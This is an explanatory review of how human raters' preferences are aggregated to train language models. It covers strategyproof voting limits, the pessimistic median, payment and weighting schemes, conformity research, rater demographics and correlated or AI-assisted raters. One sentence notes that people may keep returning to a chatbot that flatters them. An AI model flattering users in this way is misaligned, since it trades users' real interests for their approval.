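Ten raters each value the first feature at 0.1 per unit and nothing else. An eleventh values only the second feature, at 1 per unit. Nobody cares about a third feature, which might be the number of bullet points. Answer $a$ has 9.9 units of the first feature and none of the others. Answer $b$ has 0.1 units of the second feature and 9.95 of the third. The true values, summed over all eleven raters, are 9.9 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$.

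The eleventh rater now claims to value only bullet points, and reports that value as 1. The reported total for $b$ becomes 9.95, and $b$ wins. The liar gains 0.1, while the others lose 9.9 between them. In the general construction, the liar's gain and the total benefit that remains can be as small as one likes.

The useless feature happens to come with the answer the liar wants. Lying about it helps the liar because no other rater's judgements oppose the false claim, and the liar doesn't mind getting more of the feature. If the ten other raters had real opinions about bullet points, their comparisons could offset the claim.

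The example also works only if the honest raters have weak preferences. The method limits how strongly any one rater can appear to care, and here the ten honest raters' preferences combined only just reach that limit. If each of them valued the first feature at 1, $a$ would total 99 and one liar couldn't overturn it. The result is a worst case and gives little indication of how much damage a typical strategic rater would do.

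### Why strict honesty is expensive

A theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s leaves the developer few candidates for a better rule. It covers rules that don't use chance, let voters rank the options in any order, and allow at least three options to win. If no voter can ever gain by lying under such a rule, it must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite.

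Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any such election into a training problem. They use one prompt, treat each option as an answer, and give each answer its own feature. A rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, so the method must either always follow the same rater or choose between only two fixed answers.

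A method that always follows one rater can serve the group badly. Suppose it follows the first of five raters, who values answer P at 1 and answer Q at 0.99. The other four value Q at 1 and P at almost nothing. The method picks P, for a total benefit of about 1, when Q would have given 4.99. A method that can only choose between two answers does even worse if everybody wants a third.

Using a rule that involves chance doesn't solve the developer's problem. Gibbard later showed that any such rule, if it is strategyproof, must pick at random among dictatorships and rules confined to two options. Suppose each of the five raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all five share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The shared choice is worth 4.95 in total, but following a randomly drawn rater gives only about 1.

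In the worst case, any strategyproof method with $k$ raters therefore achieves at most $1/k$ of the optimal welfare, which is 20% for five raters and 1% for a hundred. More data wouldn't help, because this limit holds even when the method has every rater's exact reported preferences.

### Choices between two answers

The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options. In a majority vote between two answers, voting for the one you like less can only help it win. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a model that faces many choices, each between two given answers. It assumes that raters' values are linear in a fixed set of features, as in the examples above. If a separate vote settles each choice, and an extra vote for an answer never lowers its chance of being chosen, no rater can gain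 by lying.

One such rule picks a rater at random for each choice and follows that rater's report. The chance of picking each rater must not depend on what the raters report. Lying can then only hurt the liar, because a rater's report matters only when that rater is picked. A developer doesn't have to pick a rater each time, because a single model that varies its answers can match the average results of random picking exactly or as closely as desired.

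Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the pooled loss belongs to this strategyproof family, provided that raters make no random mistakes and the model later meets the same pairs as in training. In their setting, the model picks one of two given answers with the probability that the scores imply. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead pushes the model towards the highest-scoring of all possible answers, so a rater can gain by lowering the score of a rival answer, as two raters did by burying red in the colours example.

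Per-choice voting can still lose a lot of welfare. If a small group cares intensely about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite, following random raters usually produces the outcome the majority prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the loss has no limit in the worst case. They then estimated people's values from recorded choices in four data sets, including judgements of language-model answers by 2,387 annotators. They calculated that the random rule would lose only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare in these data sets, though some annotators of the language-model answers would have been worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The calculation assumed that the recorded choices were honest, so it estimates how much welfare the rule loses but not how well it protects against liars.

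*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives up strict strategyproofness and only bounds how much a group can gain by misreporting. It assumes that each group cares only about the probability of its favourite answer. Under this assumption, a group does best to name its true favourite, though it may still misreport the rest of its ranking.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues also settle for a bound on the gain from lying. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

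1. Fit a separate set of reward weights to each rater's comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set that contains the rater's reported values with high probability. The set shrinks as the rater supplies more comparisons.
3. Pick one point from each rater's set and take the median of each feature's weight separately. Repeat this for every possible selection of points, which gives a set of plausible medians.
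4. Find each policy's benefit under the plausible median that is worst for it, and choose the policy for which this worst case is best.

Suppose five raters value warnings at −1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 3. The median is 0.5, which is positive, so the policy should include warnings. The rater at −1 can't lower the median by reporting −100, and reporting a positive number could only raise it, which that rater doesn't want. If the developer knew every rater's reported weights exactly and could set each feature independently, reporting honestly would be each rater's best strategy, whatever the others reported.

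Estimation errors can still give raters a reason to exaggerate. If a rater mildly likes warnings, the confidence set for their preference may include negative values, and the pessimistic step could then treat them as opposing warnings. The rater can prevent this by overstating how much they like warnings. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that such exaggeration doesn't worsen their bound on welfare, because the reported preference still has the same direction as the true one.

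With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, and with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, a rater's gain from lying is at most a constant times

$$\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly rater $i$'s comparisons cover the features. It is large if, for example, the rater has rarely compared answers that differ in their warnings. The comparisons must cover every policy that a lie might produce, whereas guarantees for ordinary training usually require coverage of only the best policy. A rater can't manipulate $\kappa_i$, because it depends on the pairs they see and not on which answers they choose.

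The loss of welfare compared with the best policy is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ is the coverage of the best policy by the rater whose data cover it worst. The first term comes from using a median where welfare depends on the mean, and it shrinks as raters are added. The other comes from errors in estimating each rater's values. It shrinks with more comparisons per rater but grows with the number of raters.

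### What the guarantee requires

Ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage, the two terms are equal when $n = k^3$. Ten raters would then need 1,000 comparisons each, and a hundred raters would need a million each. These formulas are upper bounds, so the method may need fewer comparisons, but nobody has measured how many fewer. Product users who rate a few answers a year fall far short on any plausible estimate. If all raters share the same values, the first term disappears but the second keeps its factor of $k$, so the developer would do better to pool the comparisons.

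The first term also depends on the number of features. The last layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters typically has about 4,000 of them, so $\sqrt{d/k}$ drops below 1 only with more than about 4,000 raters.

The first term may not shrink if opinion is lopsided. Suppose 70% of raters value warnings at −1 and 30% value them at 3. The mean is 0.2, so warnings raise total benefit, but the median stays at −1 no matter how many raters the developer adds. The proof assumes only that raters' values are drawn independently from a distribution without heavy tails, and this example satisfies that assumption. So convergence to the best policy seems to require another condition, such as a symmetric spread of opinion.

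The rewards must be linear in features that stay fixed. Wojtowicz and colleagues rely on the same assumption and note that their guarantees apply exactly if training changes only a linear layer on top of a frozen model. If training also changes the features, as it normally does, the guarantees cover only an approximation.

The strongest assumption is that the developer can set every feature independently, so that a policy can have any combination of high and low values. This is rarely possible in language, since adding a warning makes an answer longer. When features are linked, raters can manipulate the median too. Take answers $a$ and $b$ again, with three raters whose values for brevity and warnings are (0.5, 0), (0.4, 0.6) and (2, 0.6). The medians are 0.5 and 0.6, so $a$ wins by 0.55 to 0.375. The first rater prefers $b$ and can make it win by reporting (2, 0), which raises the median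 for brevity to 2 and gives $b$ a score of 1.5 against 1.3 for $a$.

Strategyproofness also does not protect against a rater who honestly wants a harmful model, because they have no need to lie. But the median limits that rater's influence as long as most raters want the opposite.

### Paying for honest reports

Payments can make it worthwhile for groups to report their preferences honestly, while still letting the developer choose the policy with the highest total benefit. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) proves that when a developer maximises total benefit without payments, groups usually gain by misreporting. A group can understate how much it likes an answer, which makes the model more likely to give answers the group likes better.

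Economists' standard remedy is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others. In the two-rater example, the first rater's honest report causes the second no loss, so the first rater keeps the full ½. Lying causes the second rater a loss of ½, and after paying for it the first rater keeps only ¾ − ½ = ¼. But the honest second rater also owes ¼, because without them the first rater would have had $b$. Hardly any product users would pay to have their opinions count. A developer could deduct the charge from annotators' wages, but would need to know how much money each annotator's taste is worth to them.

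Other schemes don't need a known right answer, because they pay raters according to how their reports compare with those of other raters. The simplest pays for agreement, but it penalises honest raters who hold minority views. A rater from a 16% minority would match a random colleague about 16% of the time by being honest and 84% of the time by lying. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods designed for subjective judgements, such as Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum of 2004. Raters give their own answer and predict everybody else's, and they earn more for answers that turn out more common than predicted. If 16% of raters dislike warnings and people expected only 5%, those raters earn a bonus for saying so. The scheme works best for raters who care about pay, since someone who cares more about steering the model would accept the lower payment.

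Payments are most practical with hired annotators. *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers infeasible for anonymous users. It filters and weights their comparisons instead.

### Adjusting weights over time

A developer can also reward raters with influence. In the scheme that Hao and Duan (2024) propose in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, each rater states a probability $q$ that answer A is the better one. The developer averages these probabilities, using weights that start out equal, and later learns the outcome $p$, which is 1 if A was better and 0 if not. The rater's weight then changes from $w$ to

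$$w\,\big(1 - \alpha\,(q-p)^2\big)$$

with the squared error averaged over all the items in that round. A small $\alpha$ makes the weights change slowly.

Whether raters gain by misreporting depends on the exact formula for their weights. Suppose a developer instead gave a rater a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, ½ for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who believes that A has a 60% chance would expect a weight of 0.3 from reporting 60%, but 0.6 from reporting 80% or more. With the squared error, a rater minimises their expected error by stating their true belief. But raters can still gain by exaggerating under Hedge, a standard method that multiplies the weight by $e^{-\eta(q-p)^2}$. With $\eta = 1$, a rater who believes that A has a 70% chance maximises their expected weight after one round by reporting about 81%.

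This scheme assumes that raters want a large weight for its own sake, while Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that they care about the final policy. The difference affects which rules look safe. Hao and Duan argue that a plain median isn't truthful, because raters in their model want their own report to become the median. Raters who care about the result may instead exploit the weights, for example by reporting honestly for months and then using their accumulated influence on one false headline. With five raters and 500 rounds, the recommended $\alpha$ is about 0.05, so a rater who is completely wrong for a whole round loses only about 5% of their weight.

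The scheme also learns slowly. With $N$ raters and $T$ rounds, its average squared error exceeds that of the best single rater by at most $3\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$. Hao and Duan suggest weekly rounds. With 50 raters, the bound after a year is 0.58, while always answering "50%" gives an error of only 0.25. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 7,000 rounds, or 135 years. Performance in practice may be much better. In a later simulation with five workers, the most accurate one held over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds, but the other four were much less accurate.

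The outcome $p$ is the hardest part to obtain. The 2024 version takes it from customers' later experience, which rewards raters for predicting what customers will like rather than stating their own view. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) instead use questions with checkable answers, such as whether a road was congested or a radio channel was in use. They note that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks lack such checks. If a check gives the wrong result with probability $\varepsilon$, a rater's best report differs from their true belief by at most $\varepsilon$.

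They also prove that estimating reliability from agreement, as Dawid–Skene does, isn't truthful. Raters can appear reliable by reporting what they expect the majority to say. This gives the sincere minority from the earlier sections a reason to hide its view, and the method may also reverse its votes.

### Evidence from real raters and language models

Evidence that real raters behave this way is thin. Hao and Duan say that weather forecasters overstate the chance of rain because they want influence, but forecasters may do so because they expect more blame for unexpected rain than for unexpected sunshine. Hao and Duan also cite workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who falsely claimed certain demographic traits, experience or devices, but these workers did so to get better-paid work rather than to steer a result. None of the studies in this section documents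 a rater who misreported preferences to steer a language model.

To benefit from misreporting, a rater also needs knowledge that most raters lack. In the first example, the rater had to know the other rater's values, the features of both answers and the aggregation rule. An organised group that could test the model between updates could learn these things more easily.

Tests on language models are equally scarce. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs and no experiments. Hao and Duan's 2024 study used a summarisation task, but generated the raters' preferences and the correct answers at random, and reported only the weights and aggregation errors. Their 2026 study fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to classify radio channels as busy or idle. They report gains over other aggregation rules, but the raters were simulated radio network users whose reports came from signal measurements.

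## Who the raters are, and how they differ from the people in cultural-learning research

Most raters in the experiments described so far were simulated. Real raters are contractors, online workers, experts and product users, and few of them know one another or the people who will use the model. The conformist rule and part of the case for following a majority come from research on cultural learning, which is mostly about people who share a community.

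In cultural-learning research, demonstrators have already learned something, and learners watch them before deciding what to do. In AI training, the raters are the demonstrators and the model is the learner. Raters rarely see one another's judgements, so experiments on how readily people follow a crowd don't predict how raters will behave. The experiments are more useful for working out when a learner does well by following the crowd.

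### People who copy, in models and in experiments

In the simplest models, learners copy members of their own group. Those members have already tried the behaviour under similar conditions, so a common behaviour probably works. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity*, point out that the benefit of copying depends on how often the same behaviour is best for the learner and the demonstrators. Migration, changing conditions and specialised roles all make such matches less common.

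Participants in experiments often copy strangers instead. *The development of human social learning across seven societies* tested children in Brazil, the Central African Republic, Germany, Indonesia, Kenya, Namibia and Zambia. All of them watched videos of German children, to whom the experimenters gave local names. Of the 605 children, 475 chose a pipe they had seen in use, and the rest chose the unused one. Children's willingness to copy changed with age differently across societies, but their overall preference for the majority didn't differ significantly. Their odds of following the majority were 4.55 times as high if they saw the majority's demonstrations first.

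Earlier evidence on children came mainly from Western industrialised countries, and the few cross-cultural studies usually compared only two societies. *Expanding the understanding of majority-bias in children's social learning* added data on 270 children from Vanuatu.

Efferson and colleagues ran their adult experiment at the University of Lausanne. Seventy demonstrators chose repeatedly between two urns and learned from the balls they drew which one paid better. Another 76 people, the learners, saw only the final choice of each of five demonstrators. Learners followed the majority when the same colour of ball paid for both groups and the minority when opposite colours paid, and they did equally well in both cases. In a second experiment, learners who did not know whether they shared a goal with the demonstrators ignored them.

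Students are common participants in cultural-learning research. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* (2015) compared 76 British students, 70 Chinese students who had recently moved to Britain, 73 students in Hong Kong and 73 in mainland China. They played a game that paid them for the calories they collected, and the mainland group copied more than the others. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 replication of Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people hear others give an obviously wrong answer before giving their own. Of 76 political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, 59% went along with the wrong answer at least once, and the students conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

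Other studies recruit online. *Copy the In-group* used 360 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who earned 10 to 30 cents for a game of about three minutes. *Misrepresentation of group contributions undermines conditional cooperation*, a study of cooperation rather than copying, recruited 405 people in China through a labour platform that mostly offers AI-training tasks. Some participants in behavioural research are probably also AI raters, so the two groups may differ more in their tasks than in who they are.

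Researchers also disagree about how strong the evidence for conformist learning is. In 2016, Acerbi and colleagues wondered whether it had strong support, because many studies had relied on an S-shaped curve that random copying can also produce. Three years later, Morgan and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, described recent human experiments as consistently favourable to conformist learning. A developer who justifies a conformist rule by how people naturally learn is therefore relying on a finding that is not fully settled.

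### People who rate AI output

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a survey about their backgrounds, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness first when they compared answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

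Companies publish little about the raters they use now. The *Guardian* reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, paid American raters between $16 and $21 an hour. Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI developers, said in October 2025 that its experts earned more than $85 an hour on average, though they also do work other than comparing answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites reports that large AI companies hire through outside vendors, which often concentrate their workers in particular regions and charge far more than they pay those workers. Most of this reporting concerns safety labelling and content moderation, so it may not describe people who compare ordinary answers.

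Academic studies describe their raters in more detail. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website where researchers find participants. Each person judged five answers for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. The researchers defined each quality for the raters and checked that they were paying attention.

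*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) used a much smaller group of raters. Two native speakers of Chinese, two of Arabic and five of Japanese rated most of the 31,700 responses to questions about their own cultures. Another nine people rated samples of the same material and agreed closely with the original raters.

Product users are the largest group, and developers know least about them as raters. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that adults under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a similar breakdown for users who rate answers, and they may differ from users who only read them.

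### Similar and different demonstrators

The option most people choose can be right for them but wrong for a learner who faces a different problem. Bellamy, McKay and colleagues (2022), in *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?*, tested whether people notice this. They recruited 302 students at FLAME University in Pune, India. Sixty-six demonstrators chose repeatedly between two symbols and saw how many points they earned. By the last of four rounds, about 68% of them chose the better symbol.

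The other 236 students learned only from what the demonstrators did. They saw how many of six demonstrators had chosen each symbol, and read a message about whether the demonstrators were playing the same game as them or one in which the other symbol was better. They also knew how often the message was right, which was 90%, 50% or 10% of the time.

The value of following the majority depends on two probabilities. Let $M$ be the chance that the majority picks the demonstrators' best option, and $s$ the chance that the same option is best for the learner. With two options, following the majority gives the learner the right one with probability

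$$sM + (1-s)(1-M)$$

If $M$ is 80%, the majority's choice is right for the learner 74% of the time when $s = 0.9$, 50% when $s = 0.5$ and 26% when $s = 0.1$. At $s = 0.1$ the learner should follow the minority, which is right 74% of the time. At $s = 0.5$ the demonstrators' choices give the learner no useful information, even if every demonstrator chooses correctly for themselves.

The students broadly behaved as the formula recommends. They followed the majority when a reliable message said "same game" and the minority when a reliable message said "different game". When a "same game" message was right only one time in ten, they inferred that the demonstrators were probably playing a different game. But they did best when a reliable message said "same game", although other messages gave them just as much information. Half of the students played a version that paid them for matching a partner's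 choice. These students tended to follow demonstrators who seemed similar even when the message was no better than chance.

For AI training, $s$ is the chance that the answer that suits the raters also suits the user. In the earlier panel of five raters with 70% accuracy, the majority is right by the raters' own standard 83.7% of the time. If $s = 0.8$, that majority picks the user's best answer 70.2% of the time. Using 25 raters raises this to 79.0%, and no number of raters can raise it above 80%. Five raters with $s = 0.95$ would do slightly better than the 25, at 80.3%. If $s$ is below one half, more accurate raters make the result worse for the user.

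The pooled loss treats every label as though $s$ were 1. To improve on it, a developer needs evidence of how far raters and users differ, and weak evidence may not justify a change. Suppose raters and users share the best answer on 99% of questions, and a signal that is right 90% of the time indicates that they differ on one question. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they differ on it is still only 8%, so the developer should keep following the majority. If they share the best answer on 90% of questions, the same signal raises the chance to 50%. For the same reason, learners in the evolutionary model by Efferson and colleagues may not evolve to respond much to such signals if they nearly always share a best option with the demonstrators.

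### What raters lack that a community has

Several conditions make a community's majority worth copying, and raters meet some of them:

| Condition | Demonstrators in cultural-learning models | Paid raters | Product users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judgement | Partial, since they may have copied others | Usually work alone, but share instructions and screening | Usually work alone |
| Living with the consequences | Yes | Rarely | Often, but may rate before they know the result |
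| Same problem as the learner | Usually | Varies by question | Yes for themselves, less so for other users |
| Lasting ties with the learner | Usually | No | Rarely |
| What the learner observes | Conduct | Stated opinion | Stated opinion, plus conduct if the developer uses activity records |

Raters' judgments may be more independent than those of people in a community. If most people in a village use the same fishing net because they copied one skilled neighbour, their choices reflect little more than one person's experience. Five raters who have never met and judge an answer separately provide more evidence, unless they share a weakness.

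Raters have less chance to learn from the consequences of their choices than the people in cultural-learning research. In the experiments at Lausanne and Pune, demonstrators earned money from their choices and saw the results as they went along. In Lausanne, a majority of the five demonstrators ended up with their better option in 90.7% of rounds. A paid rater who approves a wrong painkiller dose never finds out what happened to the person who took it. A user might find out, but usually rates the answer just after reading it, before seeing any consequences.

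What people do can also differ from what they say they prefer. A rater may prefer a long, careful answer when reading it is their job, but skip most of it at home. Usage records show what people do, but they can also mislead, because people may keep returning to a chatbot that flatters them.

Lasting ties matter most when people benefit from doing what others do, as in the version of the Pune game that paid players for matching. A user who asks how to address a future mother-in-law needs to know her family's custom, so the majority view in her family's community is useful even if the custom is arbitrary. The majority view among raters from other countries is much less useful, however carefully they judge.

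The experiments with urns and symbols measured how the value of a majority depends on whether people share a best option. The other differences in the table follow from how raters work, and their effect on a trained model is an inference by analogy. None of the studies discussed here tested whether a majority of raters is a better guide to users' interests when the raters live with the consequences or know the users.

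The arithmetic of majority voting therefore applies to raters when they judge independently and share the user's standard. The evolutionary case for a general tendency to conform applies less well, because it assumes that common behaviours have already worked in conditions like the learner's. A developer doesn't need to rely on such a tendency if some users judge the same answers as the paid raters, because the developer can then estimate how often the raters' majority matches what users want.

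### Crowdworkers and experts on the same answers

To compare pools of raters, several people from each pool must judge the same items. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used MultiPref, a data set of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers. On 2,885 items, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The experts and the crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these items, counting ties, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. When Jha included the other items, the share with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for settling disagreements between the two crowdworkers or between the two experts.

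These figures are weaker evidence of a difference between experts and crowdworkers than they seem, because Jha doesn't compare them with how often two pairs of raters from the same pool disagree. Suppose all four raters share one standard, there are no ties, and each rater independently picks the right answer 82% of the time. The two pairs would still pick opposite winners on 8.8% of the items where both pairs are unanimous. Any two of these raters would agree on about 70% of items, which is close to many of the agreement rates for real raters. The two experts in MultiPref disagreed on half of the items, so random differences could easily explain the 9.2%.

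Another of Jha's tests is better evidence that the pools differ. Three language models judged samples of the same comparisons, and all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Random errors alone would not produce this gap if both pools made them equally often. It is unclear whether the experts had a different standard, made more mistakes or used ties differently.

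The choice of pool didn't affect the ranking of the six models that had written the answers. Jha warns that a longer ranking would be less stable, because changing the pool typically moved a model's share of wins by about 2 percentage points. If ten models were spread evenly over the same range, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing places. Jha also suspects that differences between pools would harm reward models, since they train on individual labels, but did not test this. That depends on whether the differences are systematic, since a reward model could average out random ones.

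The InstructGPT paper tested whether reward models could predict the choices of labellers they hadn't been trained on. The researchers divided their labellers into groups, trained reward models on all but one group, and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted 69.6% of that group's choices correctly, against 72.4% for labellers whose choices they had trained on. The small gap suggests that the models had learned more than the tastes of particular people. But all the labellers worked for the same project and followed the same instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the models would predict the choices of outsiders.

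### Raters' backgrounds and trained models

Ali and colleagues studied both who the raters were and the effects of training on their judgements. Men rated the model's answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than distances on the rating scale. The gaps may be smaller on everyday subjects, because all the questions concerned gender and the model was an old one without safety training.

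The researchers then trained seven small models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Training on liberals' ratings produced emotional-awareness scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives', and White and Black raters' models differed by 0.046. GPT-4o mini assigned these scores and agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

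The method for combining ratings had a larger effect on toxicity than the raters' gender did:

| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority rating for each answer | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping all ratings worked 53% better than a majority vote, but it also gave the model about three times as many training examples. Averaging the ratings worked 45% better than a majority vote, and this comparison is fairer because both methods reduce each answer to one rating. Training on answers with unanimous ratings may have failed largely for lack of data, since raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers.

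Raters within each group also disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, their agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. A developer who hired equal numbers of men and women would balance the raters by gender, but most of the disagreement would remain.

PRISM, a data set that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, covers a wider range of people, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. The participants chose what to talk about. Women and non-binary participants talked about gender more often than men did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in almost every other region did. Who the raters are can therefore affect which questions are in the data, as well as how the answers are judged. But PRISM can't show whether two groups would judge the same answer differently, because, as Jha notes, each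 conversation had only one participant.

Community Alignment, a dataset Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, contains almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. In a related survey of 15,000 people in these countries, preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models did. Even a varied pool of raters can't express a preference for different values if the two answers they compare reflect the same ones, so Zhang and colleagues recommend deliberately generating answers that differ.

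Local raters can help with questions about local life. Guo and colleagues trained several models on native speakers' ratings and got better results on cultural questions than with general preference data sets 3 to 17 times as large. One Google model's average score on questions about Arab culture rose from 5.33 to 5.84 out of 10. The larger data sets mostly contained machine-translated text and AI-generated judgements, and they covered other subjects, so the raters' origin was only one of several differences.

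The bias can also persist in a finished reward model. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes. Prompting the models to adopt a group's point of view was not enough to correct this.

### Screening and shared working conditions

Developers often select raters who agree with the researchers. This screens out careless applicants, but it can also favor those who share the researchers' mistakes. Suppose the researchers have the wrong answer to 10% of the questions on an entrance test. An applicant who answers every question correctly scores 90%, while one who makes the same mistakes as the researchers scores 100%. Hiring the top scorers would then give the developer raters who agree more often but are less accurate.

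Screening can also change a pool's composition by accident. *Perception of an ambiguous figure is affected by own-age social biases*, a psychology study, recruited 666 people through Mechanical Turk, including 418 Americans and 225 Indians. The attention check was failed by 55% of the Indian participants and 6% of the Americans. The researchers suspected that many of the Indians hadn't understood the instructions, and they kept only Americans. An AI developer who used the same check could unintentionally lose much of one country's view. *How Personality and Communication Patterns Affect Online ad-hoc Teams Under Pressure* concluded that Mechanical Turk workers from the United States and India don't represent the average person in their countries even before screening.

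Raters can also lose their independence after they are hired. The *Guardian* reported that GlobalLogic's raters met to reach a consensus when their answers differed, and one rater said the more domineering person would push the other into changing their answer. Two matching labels from such a meeting provide little more information than one label.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that shared working conditions could have a similar effect on people who never meet. Raters at one vendor may work under the same time pressure and see the same distressing material, which could shift their judgements in the same direction. To show how much information this could cost, the researchers use a standard survey formula. If raters work in clusters of $n$ people whose judgements have a correlation of $\rho$ within each cluster, the number of raters shrinks in effect by a factor of

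$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

With 1,000 raters in five clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so the pool's average is only about as precise as one from 48 independent raters. Hiring more people at the same five vendors could not raise that number above 50. If the developer instead spread the 1,000 raters over 50 clusters of 20, they would be equivalent to about 345 independent raters.

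The correlation of 0.1 is an illustration. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured it among RLHF raters, and they present the whole mechanism as a hypothesis. A shift shared by many raters could bias the result even without this correlation. If strain made 20% of judgements 15 percentage points more favourable to soothing answers, an even split would become 53:47. By the earlier sharpening formula, a policy trained with $\beta = 0.1$ would then choose the soothing answer 77% of the time.

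### Raters who ask an AI model

Raters can also lose their independence by handing the work to the same AI model. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33–46% of them used a language model. In a later study on Prolific, the researchers estimated the share at about 30%, and roughly halved it by asking people not to use AI and making it harder to copy text. Both estimates are old and come from writing tasks. People who compare two answers have less to gain from using AI, because choosing an answer is already quick, but someone who has to check a long technical answer may be strongly tempted.

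Attention checks probably won't stop this. Westwood reported in 2025 that an AI system he built to fill in online surveys passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Comparing model outputs is a different task from answering surveys, but the checks are of the same kind.

Even moderate use of AI by raters can make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose 30% of raters copy their answer from the same model, and the model and the remaining raters are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. The majority of a random panel of five is then right 79.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% if no raters copied. The majority of a very large panel is right only 70% of the time, because whenever the model is wrong, only 49% of the votes are correct.

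If the model were right 95% of the time, the same large panel would be too. On questions of fact, raters who consult a good model may therefore improve the labels, at least on smaller panels. But on questions of taste or local custom, the developer is paying for human opinion and gets the model's guess at it instead.

Language models also have their own biases. When Jha swapped the order of the two answers, the three models reversed their verdicts on 23.7% to 44.6% of items. If every rater sees the answers in the same order, those who use the same model will tend to make the same mistakes. A developer can prevent some of these shared mistakes by randomising the order separately for each rater.
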